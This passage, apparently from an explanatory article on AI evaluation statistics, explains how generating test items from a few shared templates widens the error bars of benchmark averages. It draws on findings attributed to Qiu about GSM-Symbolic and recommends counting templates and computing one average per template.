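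The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much shared templates increase the error for dilemmas. If 0.10 of the between-dilemma variance of 0.15 lies between templates, then 100 dilemmas from ten templates, asked once each, have a standard error of 10.7 points instead of 4.9. The 60% average is then accurate to within about 21 points instead of 10. More variants of the same ten templates would barely reduce the standard error, which could not fall below 10 points without new templates.

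Qiu recommends estimating the similarity within sources from earlier results or a pilot, then choosing the number of sources before running the evaluation. A pilot should cover at least 15 sources, since smaller ones gave much less reliable predictions. On GSM-Symbolic, the standard design-effect formula underestimated the increase in the standard deviation by 13% to 21%, because the comparison draw of 100 templates used up a large share of those available. A version that corrected for the limited supply was accurate to within a few percent on the median split.

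This evidence comes from maths and programming, and Qiu cautions that a similarity measured for one model may not hold for another. Nobody has published such figures for moral dilemmas. An evaluator who generates dilemmas from templates can at least state the number of templates and calculate one average per template. With ten templates, the spread of the ten averages is the right basis for the error bar, even if each average comes from hundreds of answers.
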